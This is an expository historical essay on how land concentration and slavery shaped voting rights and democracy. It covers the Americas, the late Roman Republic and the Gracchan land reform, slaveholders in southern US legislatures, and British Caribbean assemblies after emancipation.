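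Labour scarcity had a different result in Russia. Domar argued that it gave landowners there a reason to tie peasants to the estates. Northern American landowners had no such way to hold German farmers, who could go to the next state. This suggests that scarce workers gain political rights only if owners can't force them to stay, which is roughly what Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coercion implies. It also means that the elites who offered the vote weren't giving in to a threat of revolt, and Engerman and Sokoloff say directly that no such threat was needed on the frontier.

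The new voters were white men. Delaware, Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Pennsylvania all changed their constitutions to exclude Black voters around the time they eased their economic tests for voting. By the eve of the Civil War, only New York and five New England states let Black men vote. New York required only Black men to own $250 of property.

### Alabama and Mississippi

Two slave states fit the labour-scarcity explanation better than the inequality one. Alabama entered the Union in 1819 with no economic test for voters, and Mississippi, which entered in 1817, dropped its tax requirement in 1832. According to figures in Engerman and Sokoloff, 96.7 percent of adult white men voted in Alabama in 1819 and 79.8 percent in Mississippi in 1823. The historian who compiled these numbers picked each state's best year before 1824, so they overstate typical turnout in both. Alabama's turnout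 was only 52 percent in the 1824 presidential election. But in 1840 turnout was 89.8 percent in Alabama and 88.2 percent in Mississippi, against a national average of 78 percent.

Rhode Island and Louisiana had the lowest turnout that year, at 33 and 39 percent. Rhode Island had no plantations but still had its property test. Voting rules seem to have affected turnout among white men more than slavery did.

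Planters in Alabama and Mississippi accepted constitutions that divided legislative seats by white population, which gave them no formal advantage over small farmers. Both states were still trying to attract settlers at the time, and a shared right to vote also strengthened solidarity among white people. About half of Mississippi's people were enslaved, so the share of the whole population that voted was far lower than turnout among white men.

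These states fit poorly with the claim that concentrated ownership keeps the vote narrow, at least among free people. They are still consistent with capture, because small farmers could have the vote while the legislature protected the planters' interests. Turnout figures don't measure whose interests the legislature protected.

### Slavery, land and later income

According to Engerman and Sokoloff's wider theory, plantation slavery made societies unequal, inequality produced bad institutions, and these institutions made countries poorer. Nunn (2007), in *Slavery, Inequality, and Economic Development in the Americas*, tested the parts of this theory that concern income. He has no data on voting, but if inequality links slavery to later poverty, his results should show that link.

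Nunn first compared the share of the population enslaved in 1750 with income per person in 2000 across 29 countries. The raw relationship is weak and could easily be due to chance. It becomes strong when he accounts for which European power colonised each country and how densely people lived there in 1750. Jamaica, where 90 percent of people were enslaved, had an income of $3,640 per person in 2000. His estimate implies that its income would have been $11,580 if 46 percent had been enslaved, as in the Bahamas. Without Canada and the United States, the estimated effect falls by almost half, and the same calculation gives Jamaica about $6,800.

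Nunn then looked at 12 British West Indian colonies, for which British slave censuses recorded how many enslaved people worked on plantations and how large the holdings were. Slavery outside plantations, in towns or in work such as fishing and timber, had a larger estimated effect on poverty today than plantation slavery, and holdings of ten people or fewer had the largest effect. If large plantations did the damage, the pattern should be the reverse. These estimates come from only 11 or 12 places, some of which have become rich or poor for unrelated reasons, such as Trinidad's oil.

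The United States provides a much larger sample, of 37 states and 2,014 counties. Places with more slavery in 1860 had lower incomes in 2000. According to the state estimates, South Carolina, where 57 percent of people were enslaved, would have had incomes about a fifth higher without slavery. Again, large slaveholdings were not associated with lower incomes than small ones.

Nunn also tested whether slavery made places poorer by making land ownership more unequal. In 1860, states and counties with more slavery had more unequal farms, and the states with more unequal farms also had more unequal incomes in 2000. But farm inequality in 1860 doesn't predict how rich a place was in 2000, and when Nunn accounts for it, the effect of slavery gets slightly larger. He concludes that slavery made places both poorer and more unequal, but that the inequality didn't cause the poverty.

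This is a serious problem for the theory, though Nunn's measure of land inequality is rather crude. It compares only farms, so it leaves out everyone who had no farm, including all enslaved people. The census also didn't record the exact size of farms above 1,000 acres, so he had to count each as 1,000 acres, which makes a county with three enormous plantations look more equal than it was.

Nunn offers two other explanations. One is that unequal political power did the damage, but his data can't test this. The other, from the historian Gavin Wright, is that slaveholders could buy workers and move them where they liked, so slave states had little reason to provide the public services that attract free migrants. This is the frontier argument in reverse, and it fits Engerman and Sokoloff's account, in which southern frontier states offered settlers the vote but fewer of the other attractions,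 such as good public services. White men in Alabama, for example, could vote but lacked many of the things that voters elsewhere used the vote to get.

### Land inequality and the arrival of democracy

Later studies use panels, datasets that follow many countries year by year. In *Assessing the Relationship between Inequality and Democratization*, Ansell and Samuels (2015) tested their elite-competition theory on two panels, one covering 1820 to 1992 and the other 1955 to 2004. In both, autocracies with more unequal landholding were less likely to become democracies, while those with more unequal incomes were more likely to.

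*Inequality and Democratic Survival* (Ansell and Samuels, 2015) finds stronger associations in its longer panel than in the data from the 1950s onwards. In the longer panel, a rise of 0.1 in the Gini coefficient of income goes with a rise of 2.9 percentage points in an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy in a given year, and a rise of 0.1 in the land measure goes with a fall of about 1.5 points. From the 1950s onwards, the rise is about 2.1 points and the fall about 1 point, and the income result is only marginally significant. Ansell and Samuels acknowledge that the nineteenth-century income data contain a good deal of error.

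If these results hold, they favour the elite-competition theory over the model in which the rich share power to prevent a revolt.

But the land measure also depends on where people live. As *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy* (Ansell and Samuels 2018) describes it, the measure multiplies the share of farmland outside family farms by the share of people living outside cities. It includes the rural share because a few large ranches matter less politically when hardly anyone works on them. If family farms hold 20 percent of a country's farmland and 70 percent of its people live in the countryside, the country scores 0.56. If people move to cities until only 20 percent remain in the countryside, it scores 0.16, even though land ownership hasn't changed.

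So part of the estimated effect of land inequality may be the effect of urbanisation. The models account for income per person, which helps, but cities could also make democracy more likely by bringing workers together or by giving them employers other than the landlord. An economist therefore can't tell from this measure whether breaking up estates would bring democracy.

### Democratic collapse

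In *Inequality and Democratic Survival*, Ansell and Samuels use the same measure and find that democracies with high rural inequality are more likely to revert to autocracy, while income inequality makes no clear difference. In the 1950–2004 data, moving from a very low level of rural inequality to the median raises the yearly risk of collapse by 3.7 percentage points. Moving from the median to a very high level raises it by about 8 points, but this estimate is much less certain because few countries with very high rural inequality became democracies.

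Ansell and Samuels also use this result to revise a claim by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues that democracies above a certain income never collapse. They find that the safe level is about $5,000 per person where rural inequality is low and $9,000 where it is high. The lower threshold looks solid, since no democracy with low rural inequality collapsed in more than 1,100 country-years above it. The higher one is less certain, because their table implies only two collapses among the more unequal democracies between $6,000 and $9,000, in 67 country-years. Without those two collapses, the threshold would be $6,000.

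Another model separates democracies that are permanently safe from those that have only lasted so far. Its evidence on rural inequality is weak, and some versions of the calculation never reached a stable answer.

### Inequality and the quality of democracy

A democracy can get worse without collapsing. Ansell and Samuels (2018) examined over 100 countries from 1960 onwards, using three well-known ratings of democracy and measures of inequality in income, land and wealth. They compared each country with itself at different times, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the country, such as its colonial history. They found that none of these kinds of inequality had a consistent effect on the ratings.

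Their explanation is that rich people in a democracy usually have secure property and plenty of influence, so they have little reason to attack the system. They expected landowners in poor countries to be the exception, but the data didn't consistently support this either.

For income inequality among countries that stayed democratic, the result is fairly precise. A rise of 0.1 in the Gini coefficient goes with a change of between −0.6 and +0.1 on a rating scale from −10 to 10. The result for land is much less precise once the sample includes democracies that fell back into dictatorship. The best estimate is that a rise of 0.1 in rural inequality lowers the rating by 0.6, but the range runs from a fall of 1.7 to a rise of 0.5. So the 2018 paper doesn't contradict the earlier finding on collapse, and its estimate is in the same direction. Inequality also changes slowly within countries, so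 this kind of comparison is likely to miss modest effects. In richer countries alone, more income inequality did go with slightly lower scores on one of the three ratings.

The bigger difficulty is that Ansell and Samuels deliberately use ratings of procedures, such as whether elections are fair and parties can compete. They accept that the rich have more influence over policy, and they cite studies finding that American government responds largely to the wealthy. But a democracy whose policies are controlled by the rich could still get a perfect score. Their finding is therefore evidence against the idea that inequality destroys elections, but it provides little evidence about whether inequality makes elections matter less.

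Newer research, unlike some earlier work, links inequality to the erosion of democratic procedures. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, looked in 92 countries between 1995 and 2020 for episodes in which an elected leader weakened the courts or legislature and also the press, elections or civil society. They found 23, in 22 countries. In their simplest model, a country as equal as Sweden has a 4 percent chance of being in such an episode in any given year, compared with 8.4 percent for a country as unequal as the United States and 31 percent for South Africa. The link with inequality holds when they account for national income, political polarisation and the age of the democracy, and also when they measure inequality by the wealth held by the richest 1 percent.

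The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Rau and Stokes look at a later period and count only serious declines that a sitting leader caused, whereas Ansell and Samuels use small changes on a scale. Rau and Stokes's main models also compare unequal countries with equal ones. They report that the result holds when they compare each country with itself over time, but that estimate relies only on the countries that had a serious decline at some point, at most 22.

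I would put more weight on Rau and Stokes on elected strongmen, since that is what they measured. But in their account, it is ambitious politicians, rather than owners, who gain power, by taking advantage of the resentment and polarisation that inequality causes among voters. Some of those politicians, such as Evo Morales in Bolivia, then made incomes more equal.

### Causes that arrive together

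The Americas have only about thirty countries, and the factors that might explain their politics tend to occur together. Sugar colonies had slavery, small white populations, tropical diseases and mostly British, French or Dutch rulers. Spanish colonies had haciendas, large native populations and a crown that appointed the chief officials. Comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of land ownership because so much else differs. Nunn, for example, finds only a weak link between slavery and income across countries until he accounts for the coloniser.

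Comparisons also can't show whether concentrated ownership or political power came first. A table of countries in 1850 would look the same whether landowners had restricted the vote or, as in Spanish America, the land had gone to people who already had political favour.

Reforms within a country are more informative, because Chile in 1878 had much the same land, landlords and history as Chile in 1873. Engerman and Sokoloff suggest also comparing provinces or states within Argentina and within Colombia. These set many of their own voting rules and shared a coloniser, a language and a national government, but had different patterns of land ownership.

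## Roman estates and the end of the Republic

Rome allows a different kind of test because land ownership and voting both changed within one state. Roman citizens could already vote before large slave estates spread through Italy, and an emperor later took away their elections. In the traditional account, enslaved workers displaced free farmers who could vote.

The Republic lasted, by tradition, from 509 to 27 BC. Male citizens elected officials for one-year terms and voted directly on laws, while the Senate, a council of mostly former officials, guided policy. Civil wars ended this system. Julius Caesar took sole power in the 40s BC, and his heir Augustus became the first emperor.

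### The traditional account

In Appian's account, Rome took part of its Italian neighbours' land as it defeated them, and let anyone farm the portion that war had left empty in return for a tenth of the grain and a fifth of the fruit. The rich took over most of this land and came to believe that nobody would ever remove them. Their slaves multiplied because the army didn't call them up, while poverty, taxes and military service wore down the free Italians. Plutarch adds that the farmers who lost their land no longer wanted to serve or to raise children. Pliny the Elder, a Roman official who wrote an encyclopedia in the AD 70s, said that latifundia, or large estates, had ruined Italy.

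*Public land in the Roman Republic* (Roselaar, 2009) explains why historians distrust this story. By Appian's day the Roman state no longer had this kind of public land, and he didn't understand everything in the older works he used. He and Plutarch probably drew on speeches and writings by Tiberius Gracchus and his brother Gaius, so Appian's and Plutarch's books are better evidence of what the reformers believed than of what had happened on the farms. Pliny, writing a century after the Republic ended, praised the modest farms of the past but gave no figures for Italy.

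### The land law of 133 BC

According to Gaius, Tiberius got the idea for his law while travelling through Etruria, north of Rome, where he saw few free people and many foreign slaves. Roselaar thinks coastal Etruria did have many slave estates, but Tiberius wrongly assumed the rest of Italy was like it. In Roselaar's view, the serious trouble was limited to central Italy, where the rich were mostly buying up private farms, often at prices that suited the sellers. But the state had no means of taking private land, so the reformers had to make public land the issue.

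The older law that Tiberius revived limited each holder to 500 jugera of public land and to grazing 100 cattle or 500 sheep on public land. Tiberius added 250 jugera for each child. Many historians think that only two children counted, because a late summary of Livy's history of Rome gives the limit as 1,000 jugera. Roselaar finds no two-child cap in Appian and suspects that a copyist confused the Roman numerals. Adamo (2016) notes in *Sedes et rura* that a Roman writer on surveying gives the limit as 200 jugera.

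On most of these readings the law was generous to the rich. It also gave them secure possession of the land they kept, which they had never had before. Historians often assume that each poor settler received 30 jugera, but Roselaar thinks 10 more likely, since earlier settlers in Roman colonies never got more. If she is right, a rich man with two children could keep a hundred times as much land as a settler received. The settlers couldn't sell their plots, which stopped the rich from buying them back.

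Marcus Octavius, another tribune, vetoed the bill on behalf of the landholders. Tiberius asked the assembly to remove Octavius from office, and it did so once 18 of its 35 voting groups had agreed. The bill then passed, and Appian reports that the first commissioners for dividing the land were Tiberius, his brother Gaius and his father-in-law. When Tiberius ran for a second term, his supporters in the countryside were busy with the harvest. A group of senators and their followers killed him before the vote was over. Gaius, who was tribune in 123 and 122 BC, also died at the hands of his opponents. Roselaar notes that those responsible faced no serious consequences and that violence became a normal political weapon afterwards.

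The Senate let the commission continue but soon found a way to stop it. Rome's Italian allies, who were not citizens, had farmed some of the land it wanted for generations and in practice owned it. After they complained in 129 BC, the power to settle disputes passed to a consul, one of Rome's two chief officials, who promptly left for a war in Illyria. This left the commission with no new land to give out, and archaeologists have found none of its boundary stones from the next few years.

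Roselaar estimates that between 15,000 and 50,000 settlers received land, probably closer to 15,000. The lower figure is about 5 percent of the roughly 319,000 men counted in the census of 131/0 BC. That is a lot of people to settle in a few years, but not enough to restore a class of small farmers if that class had really collapsed.

### Counting citizens and slaves

Roman officials called censors regularly registered citizens and their property. Many of their totals survive, and *Roman population size* (Scheidel 2007) describes the problems in interpreting them.

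| Census | Citizens counted | Possible reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 164/3 BC | about 337,000 | |
| 136/5 BC | about 318,000 | Men avoiding military service |
| 125/4 BC | about 395,000 | Better registration, land reform |
| 86/5 BC | 463,000 | Italian allies gaining citizenship |
| 70/69 BC | 900,000 or 910,000 | More of the allies registered |
| 28 BC | 4,063,000 | Disputed |
| AD 14 | 4,937,000 | Disputed |

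The small fall in the census count before 133 BC probably helped persuade Tiberius that Italy was running short of free men. Roselaar thinks the population was growing and men were staying off the register, at a time when an unprofitable war in Spain made military service unpopular. The count of 125/4 BC was nearly a quarter higher than the one six years earlier, a rise too fast for births to explain. *Peasants, Citizens and Soldiers* (2012), by the historian Luuk de Ligt, attributes the rise partly to the land reform and partly to a lower property requirement for military service.

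Historians disagree most about the jump in the census total to four million in 28 BC. Supporters of the "low count" think Augustus began counting women and children, whom earlier totals left out. Italy would then have had about 5.5 to 6.5 million people, including slaves. Supporters of the "high count" think the censors still counted only adult men. Men aged 17 and over made up about a third of an ancient population, so there would have been more than 12 million citizens in all, and Italy's total population would have reached at least 15 million within a few decades.

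No ancient text mentions a change in the method of counting, which favours the high count. But the high count requires the earlier censuses to have missed a very large share of citizens, and Scheidel doubts that an ancient economy could have fed so many people well. Under the high count, free Italians multiplied in the same period when slaves were supposedly crowding them out. Some older versions of the low count allow for a stagnant or slightly shrinking free population, but in de Ligt's version it grows slowly. The collapse that Appian describes does not fit easily with either count.

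Estimates of slave numbers have also fallen. Peter Brunt, whose *Italian Manpower* (1971) long dominated the subject, guessed that Italy had 500,000 slaves in 225 BC and 3 million by the time of Augustus. Keith Hopkins put the later figure at about 2 million in *Conquerors and Slaves* (1978). Scheidel suggests a rise from about 200,000 to 1.2 million and argues that Italy's economy had no obvious use for 3 million. No Roman source gives a total, so all these estimates depend on guesses about how many slaves the farms, workshops and households could have employed.

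Even Scheidel's lower estimate implies a large trade in people. Because many slaves died young and relatively few were women, he calculates that increasing the slave population by 1 million over two centuries required importing 3 to 4 million people.

Roman landowners bought slaves, which suggests that free workers were scarce or expensive, but land reformers described a countryside full of free men without work. Scheidel sees no way to reconcile the two at present. Landowners may have preferred slaves partly because, as Appian pointed out, the army could call up free labourers. De Ligt thinks this risk also made landowners reluctant to rent land to the poor.

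### Farm families and field surveys

Rosenstein's *Rome at War* challenges the view, once held by many historians, that long overseas wars ruined small farms by taking away the men who worked them. As Roth (2005) explains in a review of the book, Roman men usually married in their late twenties or early thirties, after their military service, and only then set up their own farms. The sons who went to war came from households that had more labour than they could use.

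Rosenstein attributes the shortage of land to population growth. After the war against Hannibal ended in 201 BC, the birth rate rose, and families divided their farms among more and more heirs until many plots were too small to live on. He estimates that slaves were less than 10 percent of the population in 168 BC. He also argues that large slave plantations needed a Mediterranean-wide market for Italian goods, which did not exist until the first century BC. If he is right, the estates did not cause the land shortage that the Gracchi faced.

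Rosenstein's argument depends on a model of births and deaths, which relies on army sizes and casualties reported by Livy, who wrote more than a century after most of the events. Roth finds the case convincing overall but disputes an important number, the share of citizens who owned enough to qualify for the army. Rosenstein estimates 90 percent, while Brunt estimates 50 percent. Roth considers the first too high and the second too low, and asks why Rome would have needed a separate category for the poor if hardly anyone was in it.

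De Ligt accepts that the population grew but gives slavery a larger role. In his account, more free people and more slaves competed for the same land while Rome founded fewer colonies, so more citizens fell below the property requirement for the army. The number of eligible recruits therefore shrank even as the rural population grew, which would explain why the Gracchi thought Italy was emptying.

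Archaeologists test these claims by walking across ploughed fields in rows and collecting pottery from the surface. A scatter of tile and pottery marks a lost building. The size of the scatter suggests whether the building was a farm or a villa, and the style of the pottery gives a rough date. Launaro's *Peasants and Slaves* brought together surveys covering more than 5,000 rural sites. De Ligt (2012), reviewing the book, agrees with Launaro that farm sites became more common in most surveyed areas, which makes it hard to maintain that slavery sent the free rural population into irreversible decline. *The Voice of the Silent Majority*, a study of survey archaeology, likewise concludes that villas added to peasant farming and did not replace it.

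But the surveys are poor at dating changes within a century. One common type of pottery was used from about 350 to 30 BC, so it can't show whether farmers were losing land in the decades before 133 BC. Launaro's later period runs to AD 100, and de Ligt points out that it includes more than a century of peace. In the Tiber Valley, more than 60 percent of the sites date from the first century AD. Small farms could have declined under the Republic and recovered under the emperors without changing the totals much.

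Identifying the buildings is also difficult. In one survey every site larger than 500 square metres counted as a villa, while in another a site of up to 800 square metres counted as a medium-sized farm. Of eight sites excavated in Tuscany, only two turned out to be possible farms, according to The Past's *The Roman Peasant Project, 2009-2014*.

Above all, pottery can't show who owned a farm. A small farmhouse could belong to an independent citizen or to a landlord who rented it out, and only the independent citizen loses political standing when estates grow. Adamo goes further, arguing that most peasants owned little or no land at any time in the Republic. If he is right, there was never an age of independent farmers. He suggests that the discontent of the 130s BC came from growing inequality rather than utter poverty.

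### What a vote was worth

The centuriate assembly, which elected the consuls, divided Roman citizens by wealth into 193 groups called centuries, each with one vote. In the early arrangement that Livy describes, the cavalry and the richest class held 98 centuries, a majority. A reform in the third century BC seems to have cut this to 88, so the rich then needed some support from the class below. Citizens with almost no property shared a single century.

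Land concentration did not create this voting system, which was older than the large estates. But it could make the system less representative without any change in the law, much as it did in the sugar colonies. A farmer who sold his land would probably drop to a lower class at the next census, where his vote counted for less. Any estimate of how often this happened depends on who is right in the dispute between Rosenstein and de Ligt, because the army's property requirement was also the threshold for the lowest voting class.

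The assembly that passed the land law gave much less weight to wealth. Citizens voted in 35 groups called tribes, 31 rural and four urban, according to where they were registered. But all voting took place in Rome, so a farmer who lived several days' walk away could rarely attend. A farmer who moved to Rome but stayed on the roll of his old rural tribe may even have gained influence. Rome's allies revolted in 91 BC, which Roselaar blames partly on the loss of public land, and they won citizenship afterward. The number of citizens rose sharply, but most of the new ones lived too far away to vote.

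In the same decades, ordinary citizens gained the protection of a secret ballot. Voters had previously spoken their choice aloud to an official, so a patron or landlord could easily learn it. Between 139 and 107 BC, four laws introduced written ballots, first for elections, then for most trials, then for votes on new laws, and finally for treason trials. Cicero later complained that the ballot had destroyed the influence of the aristocracy.

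It is hard to see how these laws passed if concentrated land had already given the rich control of the assemblies. Under Acemoglu and Robinson's persistence theory, the elite may have lost some of its old control and spent more on gaining influence by other means. The Republic passed at least four laws against electoral corruption between 67 and 52 BC, which is consistent with this. But candidates would have spent more anyway, because winning office led to governing a province and had become more profitable.

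### Soldiers, grain and the end of elections

In 107 BC the consul Gaius Marius accepted volunteers who owned no property. In the traditional view, this produced armies of landless men who depended on their general for a farm when they retired, and so would follow him against the state. In 88 BC Lucius Sulla became the first general to march his army on Rome.

The change was probably more gradual than that. The property requirement had been falling for decades, and Roselaar argues that families with adult sons had long relied on army service for extra income. Sulla's soldiers also seem to have feared losing the loot from a rich war in the East to another army.

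Land mattered more as the civil wars went on. The Senate had no regular system of retirement payments for soldiers, so each general had to win land for his men by political pressure or force. Roselaar writes that most of the remaining public farmland went to veterans under Sulla, and later generals had to buy or confiscate land. In the late 40s BC the future Augustus and his allies used their military power to take farms from owners in many Italian towns and give them to soldiers. In Virgil's first *Eclogue*, a poem from those years, a farmer laments that a soldier will have his fields.

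Scheidel estimates the total paid to these soldiers between 69 and 29 BC at 1 billion denarii or more, when a legionary's basic pay was at most 225 denarii a year. He takes this as a sign that labour was scarce, since generals could have paid less if many men had been desperate. But rival generals were also competing for the same experienced troops, and they were paying for loyalty as well as labour.

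Landless soldiers had depended on their generals largely because the Senate left it to the generals to provide for them. Augustus later dealt with this problem without dividing up the estates. In AD 6 he set up a treasury, funded by taxes on inheritances and sales, to pay soldiers a cash sum when they retired.

Cheap grain created a similar bond between politicians and the urban poor. Gaius Gracchus introduced a regular supply at a subsidised price, and Roselaar notes that he relied on city voters more than his brother had. In 58 BC the tribune Publius Clodius made the grain free. The list of recipients had grown to about 320,000 people by the time Caesar cut it to 150,000. Some recipients must have come from families that had lost or sold their land, but nobody knows what share, because the city also attracted freed slaves and people looking for work.

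While elections mattered, politicians had a reason to offer voters grain. Emperors kept supplying it after elections had ended, partly because hungry crowds could still riot. The poor of Rome kept the grain they had won with their votes, but they no longer had a say over who provided it.

In AD 14, the first year of the emperor Tiberius's reign, the choice of officials moved from the assemblies to the Senate. Tacitus, a Roman historian, writes that the people did nothing but grumble and that senators were glad to be free of the cost and humiliation of campaigning. By then the elections decided little, because Caesar had chosen many of the winners himself and Augustus had recommended candidates whom voters could not easily reject.

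### How much land concentration explains

Land concentration probably contributed to the fall of the Republic, but it does not look like the main cause. Its clearest effect was on the crisis of 133 BC, when a dispute over who could use public land led to the first of many political killings. It also helped make land a reward that generals could offer their soldiers. But 84 years passed between the death of Tiberius Gracchus and the civil war that brought Caesar to power. In that time Rome gained rich provinces, and commanders such as Caesar held them for years at a stretch, with armies and incomes that no earlier politician had. A Republic of small farmers with the same provinces and commands might well have fallen too.

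Scheidel raises another problem for any explanation based on pressure on land. Italy's population was at least as large under Augustus as before, and probably still growing. Augustus founded no more colonies for veterans after 14 BC, yet there was little unrest over land. If land shortage alone had brought down the Republic, one would expect it to have caused trouble for the emperors too.

The large landowners did not end up in control either. The men who took power in 43 BC published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, and seized their property. Under the emperors, senators kept their estates only while they stayed in the emperor's favor. Pliny reports that six men owned half of the province of Africa until the emperor Nero had them killed.

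## Election and legislature records

In the nineteenth century, clerks recorded who sat in each legislature, census takers asked the same men what they owned, and a few assemblies printed how each member voted. Historians can use these records to count the seats that owners held and, in some places, to see how those owners voted. By contrast, no list survives of the men who voted in a Roman assembly, so nobody can count how many of them depended on a landlord.

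### Slaveholders in southern legislatures

Before the Civil War the legislature was the most important branch of government in the southern states. Wooster (1965), in *Membership in Early Texas Legislatures, 1850-1860*, notes that early in the period legislatures chose nearly all state officials, including the governor. They kept control of lawmaking and spending even after democratic reforms, and they chose each state's two US senators.

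Wooster also counted the legislators of 1860 who owned slaves. The table compares his counts for eight states with the share of free families that owned slaves in the 1860 census. Macmillan reprints his counts for fourteen states.

| State | Families owning slaves | Legislators owning slaves | Legislators owning 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 28% | 85.8% | 36.6% |
| South Carolina | 46% | 81.7% | 55.4% |
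| Alabama | 35% | 76.3% | 40.8% |
| Mississippi | 49% | 73.4% | 49.5% |
| Virginia | 26% | 67.3% | 24.2% |
| Texas | 28% | 54.1% | 18.1% |
| Maryland | 12% | 53.4% | 19.3% |
| Missouri | 13% | 41.2% | 5.3% |

Slaveholders had more than their share of legislative seats in every state, from about one and a half times their share in Mississippi to more than four times in Maryland. Planters were even more overrepresented, making up about 3 percent of North Carolina's white families and more than a third of its legislators.

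The high share of slaveholders in southern legislatures doesn't prove that planters controlled the elections. Legislators are usually richer and older than the people who vote for them, and rich Southerners tended to hold their wealth in slaves. Robinson (2025), in *An Analysis of Slaveholders According to the 1850 Census*, finds that men held 90 percent of enslaved people and that married men were more likely than single men to own any. Most legislators were settled men of this kind, so some of the gap in slave ownership between legislators and voters would have appeared even if voters had ignored it. A similar count of rich merchants in northern legislatures would help show how much of the gap was peculiar to the South.

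A legislature of rich men with different businesses will disagree about what to tax, whereas planters had most of their money in the same asset.

### Seats for people who could not vote

The US Constitution gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its free population plus three-fifths of its enslaved population. Southern delegates had wanted to count enslaved people in full, although none of them could vote, and many northern delegates had wanted to leave them out.

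After the 1790 census Congress allowed one seat for every 33,000 people and ignored fractions. Virginia had about 455,000 free people and 293,000 enslaved people, so the calculation was:

455,000 + (3/5 × 293,000) = about 631,000, and 631,000 ÷ 33,000 = 19.1, which gave 19 seats.

Virginia would have received 13 seats if only free people had been counted and 22 if everyone had. Pennsylvania had about 431,000 free people, nearly as many as Virginia, but hardly any slaves, and it got 13 seats. The six southern states from Maryland to Georgia, including Kentucky, together held 47 of the 105 seats. At the same ratio, their free populations alone would have given them 33.

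The three-fifths clause also affected presidential elections, because each state had as many electors as it had members of Congress. Thomas Jefferson beat John Adams by 73 electoral votes to 65 in 1800, and the extra southern electors probably made the difference.

The link between slave ownership and de jure power was unusually direct, since every 55,000 additional enslaved people brought a state another seat in Congress. But the benefit went to the whole state, so even a Virginia farmer who owned no slaves had more weight in Congress than a Pennsylvania farmer. Legislators needed other rules to tilt power towards planters within a state.

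South Carolina had the most elaborate rules tying representation to property. From 1808 its lower house had 124 seats, half allocated by white population and half by taxes paid. A district with 1/62 of the state's white population that paid 3/62 of its taxes would get four seats, the same as a district with three times as many white residents that paid a third as much tax. The districts that paid the most tax per white resident were on the coast, where plantations were largest. Small coastal parishes also had their own senators. To represent his home district in the lower house, a man needed 500 acres and ten slaves, or other land worth £150. The legislature, not the voters, chose the state's presidential electors until the Civil War.

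In Virginia the dispute was between the planters of the east and the small farmers west of the Blue Ridge, where most white Virginians lived by 1850. Eastern politicians feared that a western majority would tax slaves to pay for roads and canals. The constitution of 1851 gave the vote to all adult white men and gave the west a majority in the lower house, but it reserved 30 of the 50 senate seats for the east. The planters agreed to the wider franchise only after writing their main tax privilege into the constitution. It limited the tax on a slave to the tax on $300 worth of land, though a healthy adult often sold for several times that, and it exempted enslaved children under twelve.

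Districting can't be the whole explanation, however. Alabama and Mississippi apportioned seats by white population, but voters there still gave planters at least two-fifths of the seats.

### Why poorer white men kept the vote

The vote kept expanding to include poorer white men despite the planters' power, partly because states competed for settlers. This competition mattered most on the frontier.

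Planters also needed other white men to help control enslaved people. Southern states called on ordinary white men for the militia and for slave patrols, which rode the roads at night, checked passes and searched cabins. In 1829 landless men in Richmond petitioned Virginia's constitutional convention, complaining that the state called them to fight in wartime but did not let them vote. A western delegate argued that a slave state would one day need every free white man and should give all of them a stake in its government. The convention widened the franchise but kept a property test. Their part in holding others in slavery gave these men some leverage.

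Race gave poorer white men a further reason to support the system. Macmillan argues that planters held on to office by persuading small farmers that what was good for slaveholders was good for them too. Many white voters seem to have believed politicians who told them that slavery made all white men equals and that abolition would force them to compete with freed people for land and work.

Voters sometimes opposed the planters' interests. North Carolina taxed an adult slave at the same flat rate as a free man, whatever the slave was worth. In the 1860 election for governor, the opposition party campaigned to tax slaves by value, as the state taxed land, and won about 47 percent of the vote. The leaders of that party also owned slaves, so the campaign was partly a dispute among the rich. Even so, the tax was openly contested in the state whose legislature had the highest share of slaveholders.

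Public schools were the most obvious thing poorer white Southerners lacked. In 1850 about a fifth of native-born white adults in the South could not read and write, compared with about 3 percent in the mid-Atlantic states and less than 1 percent in New England. Planters could hire tutors and had little reason to pay taxes for their neighbours' children. But North Carolina had one of the best public school systems in the South by the 1850s, which suggests that slaveholding legislators did not always refuse to pay for schools. Scattered settlement probably also made schools expensive.

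It's difficult to tell from this evidence whether planters had captured these states, because laws protecting slavery would look much the same whether small farmers wanted them or failed to stop them.

### Who replaced the planters in the Caribbean

The British Caribbean offers better evidence on this question because the membership of its assemblies changed dramatically after emancipation. In *Elite Identity and Political Accountability*, Carvalho and Dippel (2016) studied ten sugar islands. They collected the names of elected members from the annual reports each colony sent to London, determined each man's race from local histories, and identified the planters from slave registers and plantation surveys.

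At emancipation, 2 or 3 percent of the islanders were white, about 8 percent were of mixed race, and nearly all the rest were newly freed Black people. Many white families then left for England. Freed people who bought ten acres could vote, but few could afford the much larger property required to sit in the assembly, so they mostly voted for mixed-race candidates. Some of these men had inherited property from white fathers, and others had worked their way up. Brutus Murray, born a slave in Tobago in 1797, was a sharecropper in 1842, an estate manager in 1852 and the owner of two estates by 1870. Within thirty years of emancipation, mixed-race members held a large minority or a majority of assembly seats on nine of the ten islands.

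British officials expected the new members to help the people who had elected them, but policy hardly changed. The assemblies kept passing laws against squatting and vagrancy, which pushed people back into plantation work. They taxed small plots more per acre than large estates and spent little on schools or health.

Carvalho and Dippel examined individual votes in Jamaica, which kept the fullest record. Mixed-race merchants and professionals were about four percentage points less likely than white planters to support bills that favoured the elite at the citizens' expense. Mixed-race planters voted much as white planters did. The gap between white planters and mixed-race members was wider across all bills, including procedural ones.

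These members also changed how they voted as the white planters lost seats. For each percentage point the white planters' share of the assembly fell, a mixed-race planter became about one point more likely to support such a bill, and a mixed-race merchant about 0.4 points more likely. Carvalho and Dippel call this "stepping up". A member who profits from low wages but needs Black voters can safely vote against a wage-cutting bill while the white planters have enough votes to pass it. Once they lack those votes, he has to vote for the bill or lose its benefit.

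Votes on the franchise followed the same pattern. In 1854 nine of twelve mixed-race members opposed a bill to tighten Jamaica's voting qualifications, which narrowly failed. In 1859 seven of thirteen supported a stricter bill, which passed.

The evidence for stepping up comes from about a hundred men on one island. The white planters' share fell steadily over the period, so anything else that changed steadily could have produced the same result. Historians cited by Carvalho and Dippel describe mixed-race families growing socially closer to white families in these years, and that alone might have changed how they voted.

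By 1877 every island except Barbados had given up its elected assembly for direct British rule. Dippel's earlier account stressed planters' fear of a Black majority. Carvalho and Dippel now argue that mixed-race members helped end the assemblies because they no longer wanted to answer to their own voters. Five of the assemblies had mixed-race majorities when they dissolved themselves. Only two islands recorded the votes of individual members. In Grenada eight of thirteen mixed-race members voted for dissolution, and in St Vincent five of nine did. On Nevis, small landholders petitioned against dissolution.

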